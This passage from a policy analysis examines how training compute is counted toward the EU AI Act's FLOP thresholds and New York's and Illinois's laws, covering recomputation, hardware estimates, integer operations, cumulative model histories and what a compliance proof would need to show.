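| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one | No |
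| Training reward models, which score another model's answers, and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. But if the data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards every sample, none of that compute counts. Keeping one sample could therefore add the compute for the other 99.

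The list also leaves some common work unclassified. It excludes training a reward model but doesn't cover running one, which many reinforcement learning jobs do for every attempt. The general rule would seem to include that compute, since the reward model's scores help determine the updates. The list doesn't cover steps that a job repeats after a crash either. These could add 10% to the example transformer's total, although the discarded updates contribute nothing to the final weights.

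### One run on both sides of 10²³

Recomputation raises the example transformer's training compute from 8.53 × 10²² FLOPs to 1.05 × 10²³, or to 1.14 × 10²³ if the program repeats the whole forward pass. Either increase puts the training compute above the 10²³ threshold, although the finished model is the same apart from rounding.

The Commission explicitly excludes recomputation only from cumulative compute, the measure used for the 10²⁵ threshold. For models without systemic risk, training compute means compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Read literally, this could include recomputation, because the program calculates the updates from the recomputed activations.

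That reading is hard to sustain because another passage of the annex requires providers to include all directly contributing compute in the cumulative figure. If recomputation were a direct contribution, that passage would require providers to count it, while the list of exclusions would let them leave it out. The two are consistent only if recomputation isn't a direct contribution, in which case it doesn't count toward 10²³ either. The Commission's own calculations support this, since it applied the 6PD formula, which has no term for recomputation, to six of the eight models it used to justify the 10²³ threshold.

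On this reading, the example transformer's official figure is 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, which puts the model below the threshold. The developer can't be certain that the reading is correct, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The exclusion also applies inside kernels. In the example, a fused operator uses about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs to recompute attention scores. A checker can exclude these FLOPs only if it has a formula that lists the repeated product separately.

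The state laws are harder to apply to recomputation. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) refers to the "quantity of computing power" used in training and lists no exclusions. The plain meaning of that phrase is the work that the chips did. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs without recomputation would take 1.07 × 10²⁶ with a full repeat of the forward pass, so the law would probably cover it only if it were trained with recomputation.

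### Correcting the hardware estimate

If a provider uses the Commission's hardware method and takes utilisation from hardware counters, the result includes recomputation.

Suppose the example transformer trains for 80,000 GPU hours on H100s with a measured utilisation of 40%. The formula gives 1.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, a quarter of this work is recomputation, so the utilisation that matters for the law is 30%, which gives 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. A provider who calculates MFU from a correct formula that excludes recomputation has already made this correction, and making it again would undercount the compute.

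The uncorrected estimate is too high by 25% of the reported figure, which is within the Commission's 30% margin, yet it wrongly puts the model above the threshold.

One of the Commission's examples has this problem. Model B, an image generator, was trained for 200,000 GPU hours on A100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOPs. If that 50% included a full repeat of the forward pass, the corrected figure would be 8.1 × 10²². The guidelines don't specify which kind of utilisation the 50% is.

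### Counting integer operations

The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations. The Commission's rule counts these operations equally at any precision but does not mention integer arithmetic. A developer who trained with 8-bit integers, or used them to emulate higher-precision multiplication, could therefore argue that most of the work does not count toward the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exclusions. They define training compute as a number of operations, "typically" floating-point. Counting operations in any number format is the better rule, because the format has little to do with the reason for regulating compute. The American state laws already include integer operations as well.

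The change is small for a checker, because the operation count of a matrix product depends only on the matrices' shapes. The law would still have to define an operation more narrowly than "anything an integer unit does". Chips constantly use integers to calculate memory addresses and count loop passes, and these instructions don't appear in the tensor graph. A rule limited to arithmetic on tensor entries would include 8-bit matrix products and exclude those instructions.

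### Adding bounds over a model's history

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the same provider. For example, the compute for Moonshot AI's K3 also counts toward the total for K3.1 Pro. Splitting the work into separate jobs doesn't lower the legal total, but it can hide that total from anyone who checks each job individually.

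To calculate the total, an analyst first needs the set of jobs that count. For a model M, this set H(M) contains:

- the jobs that trained M
- every job in the history of any model whose weights went into M
- the jobs that wrote M's private synthetic data

The count therefore includes all the compute in the history of a model's weights, but for training data it includes only the compute used to generate the data. It excludes the training of the model that generated the data, because that is the training of a parent model. If a model learns from its own answers, its pre-training counts once, as part of the history of its weights.

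If B_j is a sound upper bound on the counted work in job j, then

cumulative compute of M ≤ sum of B_j over all jobs j in H(M)

H(M) is a set, so each job appears in it only once, even when a developer merges models that share a job. Suppose the developer of the example transformer fine-tunes two copies on 20 billion tokens each and averages their weights. Each copy has a total of 8.62 × 10²² FLOPs. The merged model's total is 8.70 × 10²², which is the pre-training plus two rounds of fine-tuning. Adding the two copies' totals would give 1.72 × 10²³, because it would count the pre-training twice. Keeping a separate entry for each source in the FLOP log avoids the same mistake.

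The next table shows one possible history of the example transformer. All the models have the same size, and every written answer fills the 2,048-token context. The last column uses the reading of the 10²³ rule given above, under which writing data does not count as a direct contribution.

| Job | FLOPs | Counts toward 10²⁵? | Counts toward 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 2 trillion tokens | 8.53 × 10²² | Yes | Yes |
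| Recomputation during pre-training | 2.84 × 10²² | No | No |
| Trial runs on 200 billion tokens, with the weights discarded | 8.5 × 10²¹ | No | No |
| Writing 100 million answers, of which the developer keeps 10 million | 2.8 × 10²¹ | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the 10 million answers | 8.7 × 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model on 10 billion tokens | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | No | No |
| Evaluation on 1 million answers | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | No | No |
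| Total | 1.26 × 10²³ | 8.90 × 10²² | 8.62 × 10²² |

Generating the answers takes over three times as much compute as training on them, mostly because the developer discards 90 million of them. For a model that learns mainly from its own attempts, data generation could account for most of the total compute, which a bound on the training graph alone would miss.

An upper bound may include work that the law leaves out. To show that this model is below 10²⁵, the developer can add up every row and report 1.26 × 10²³ without justifying any exclusions. The exclusions matter for the 10²³ threshold, because the full total is above it but the part that legally counts is not. Leaving out a job that does count is dangerous, because the sum is then no longer a sound bound.

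### What a proof would have to attest

A proof that a model is below a threshold has to connect the bounds on its jobs to one particular set of weights. It would need to establish five things:

1. **The starting point.** The first job began from random weights. If the developer declares the seed, a checker can generate the same weights and compare them.
2. **The work in each job.** The declared program has a sound bound under the law's counting rule, and the chips ran that program.
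3. **The links between jobs.** The weights at the end of one job are the weights at the start of the next. The record can store a hash of the weights at both points, and the checker confirms that the hashes match. Synthetic data need the same link to the job that wrote them.
4. **The exclusions.** Any work the developer leaves out fits one of the law's categories.
5. **Completeness.** No other job contributed to the model.

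The links make it hard to hide extra training. If a developer trained the weights further between two declared jobs, the hashes would no longer match. The developer could instead claim that the extra training happened inside a declared job, so someone still has to verify that each job turned its declared input into its declared output.

Hidden data generation is harder to detect. A file of synthetic answers contains no reliable evidence of how much compute was used to generate it or how many other answers the developer rejected. A checker can prove that training used a particular file, but it needs records from the chips that generated the file to establish both figures. If another company's model generated the answers, the records have to come from that company.

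Some exclusions are easier to prove than others. Recomputation is the easiest, because the checker can compare a repeated operator with the original and confirm that both have the same inputs. Most of the other categories can't be identified from the graph. The example transformer would use the same graph to answer a million questions for an evaluation, where the developer only wants the score, as for data generation, where the developer later trains on the answers. A job's status can even change after it has finished, because a developer who publishes a synthetic dataset could apparently subtract the compute used to generate it from the total.

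New York's definition includes the original training run and the modifications a developer makes to an earlier model. A company that fine-tunes another developer's open model may not know how much compute went into training it, so the company's proof can only be complete if the original developer publishes a certificate with the weights. The EU has separate rules for companies that modify another provider's model.

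### How much precision a threshold needs

The usual argument for relying on estimates is that most models are far from any threshold. If models' training compute were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²² to 10²⁶, only about 7% of them would fall within the 30% margin around any one threshold in the middle of that range.

The purpose of the thresholds also supports this view. Erben and colleagues think they work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. An error of 30% would rarely change that list much. The legal consequences are also flexible, because a provider can argue that its model above 10²⁵ lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ that has them.

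But models cluster around 10²³. The Commission chose this number because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters. Of the eight models in its annex, Model B at 1.08 × 10²³ and Model C at 1.30 × 10²³ could be on either side of the threshold once the margin is applied. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that possibly were. Providers know details of their models that outsiders have to guess, so this overstates the uncertainty for them, but a regulator might have to ask about that many cases.

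The higher thresholds will have more borderline cases as models grow. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Near a threshold, an exact count can show which side a workload falls on when an estimate can't. If the example transformer's compute were reported as an estimate of 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, the true value could be as high as 1.11 × 10²³. A count of the declared graph rules out anything above 10²³, provided that recomputation doesn't count toward the threshold. The legal uncertainty about recomputation is as large as the estimate's margin of error, so a clearer definition would help about as much as a better count and take much less work.

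Static counts are most useful before training starts, which is when both European and American rules first require a compute figure. The Commission expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run and to keep monitoring it afterwards if the estimate is below 10²⁵. New York's law covers a developer who has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A developer can get a figure from a static count at that stage if it also declares limits on later fine-tuning and data generation, which are often undecided when pre-training begins.

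Under the laws now in force, a careful estimate is usually enough, because crossing a threshold brings duties, not a ban. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that could restrict the computing resources AI companies use. A hard limit would require a more precise estimate, because developers would have a reason to plan their runs as close to it as they could. A developer who reported exactly the permitted amount, with a 30% margin of error, might have used 1.3 times that amount.
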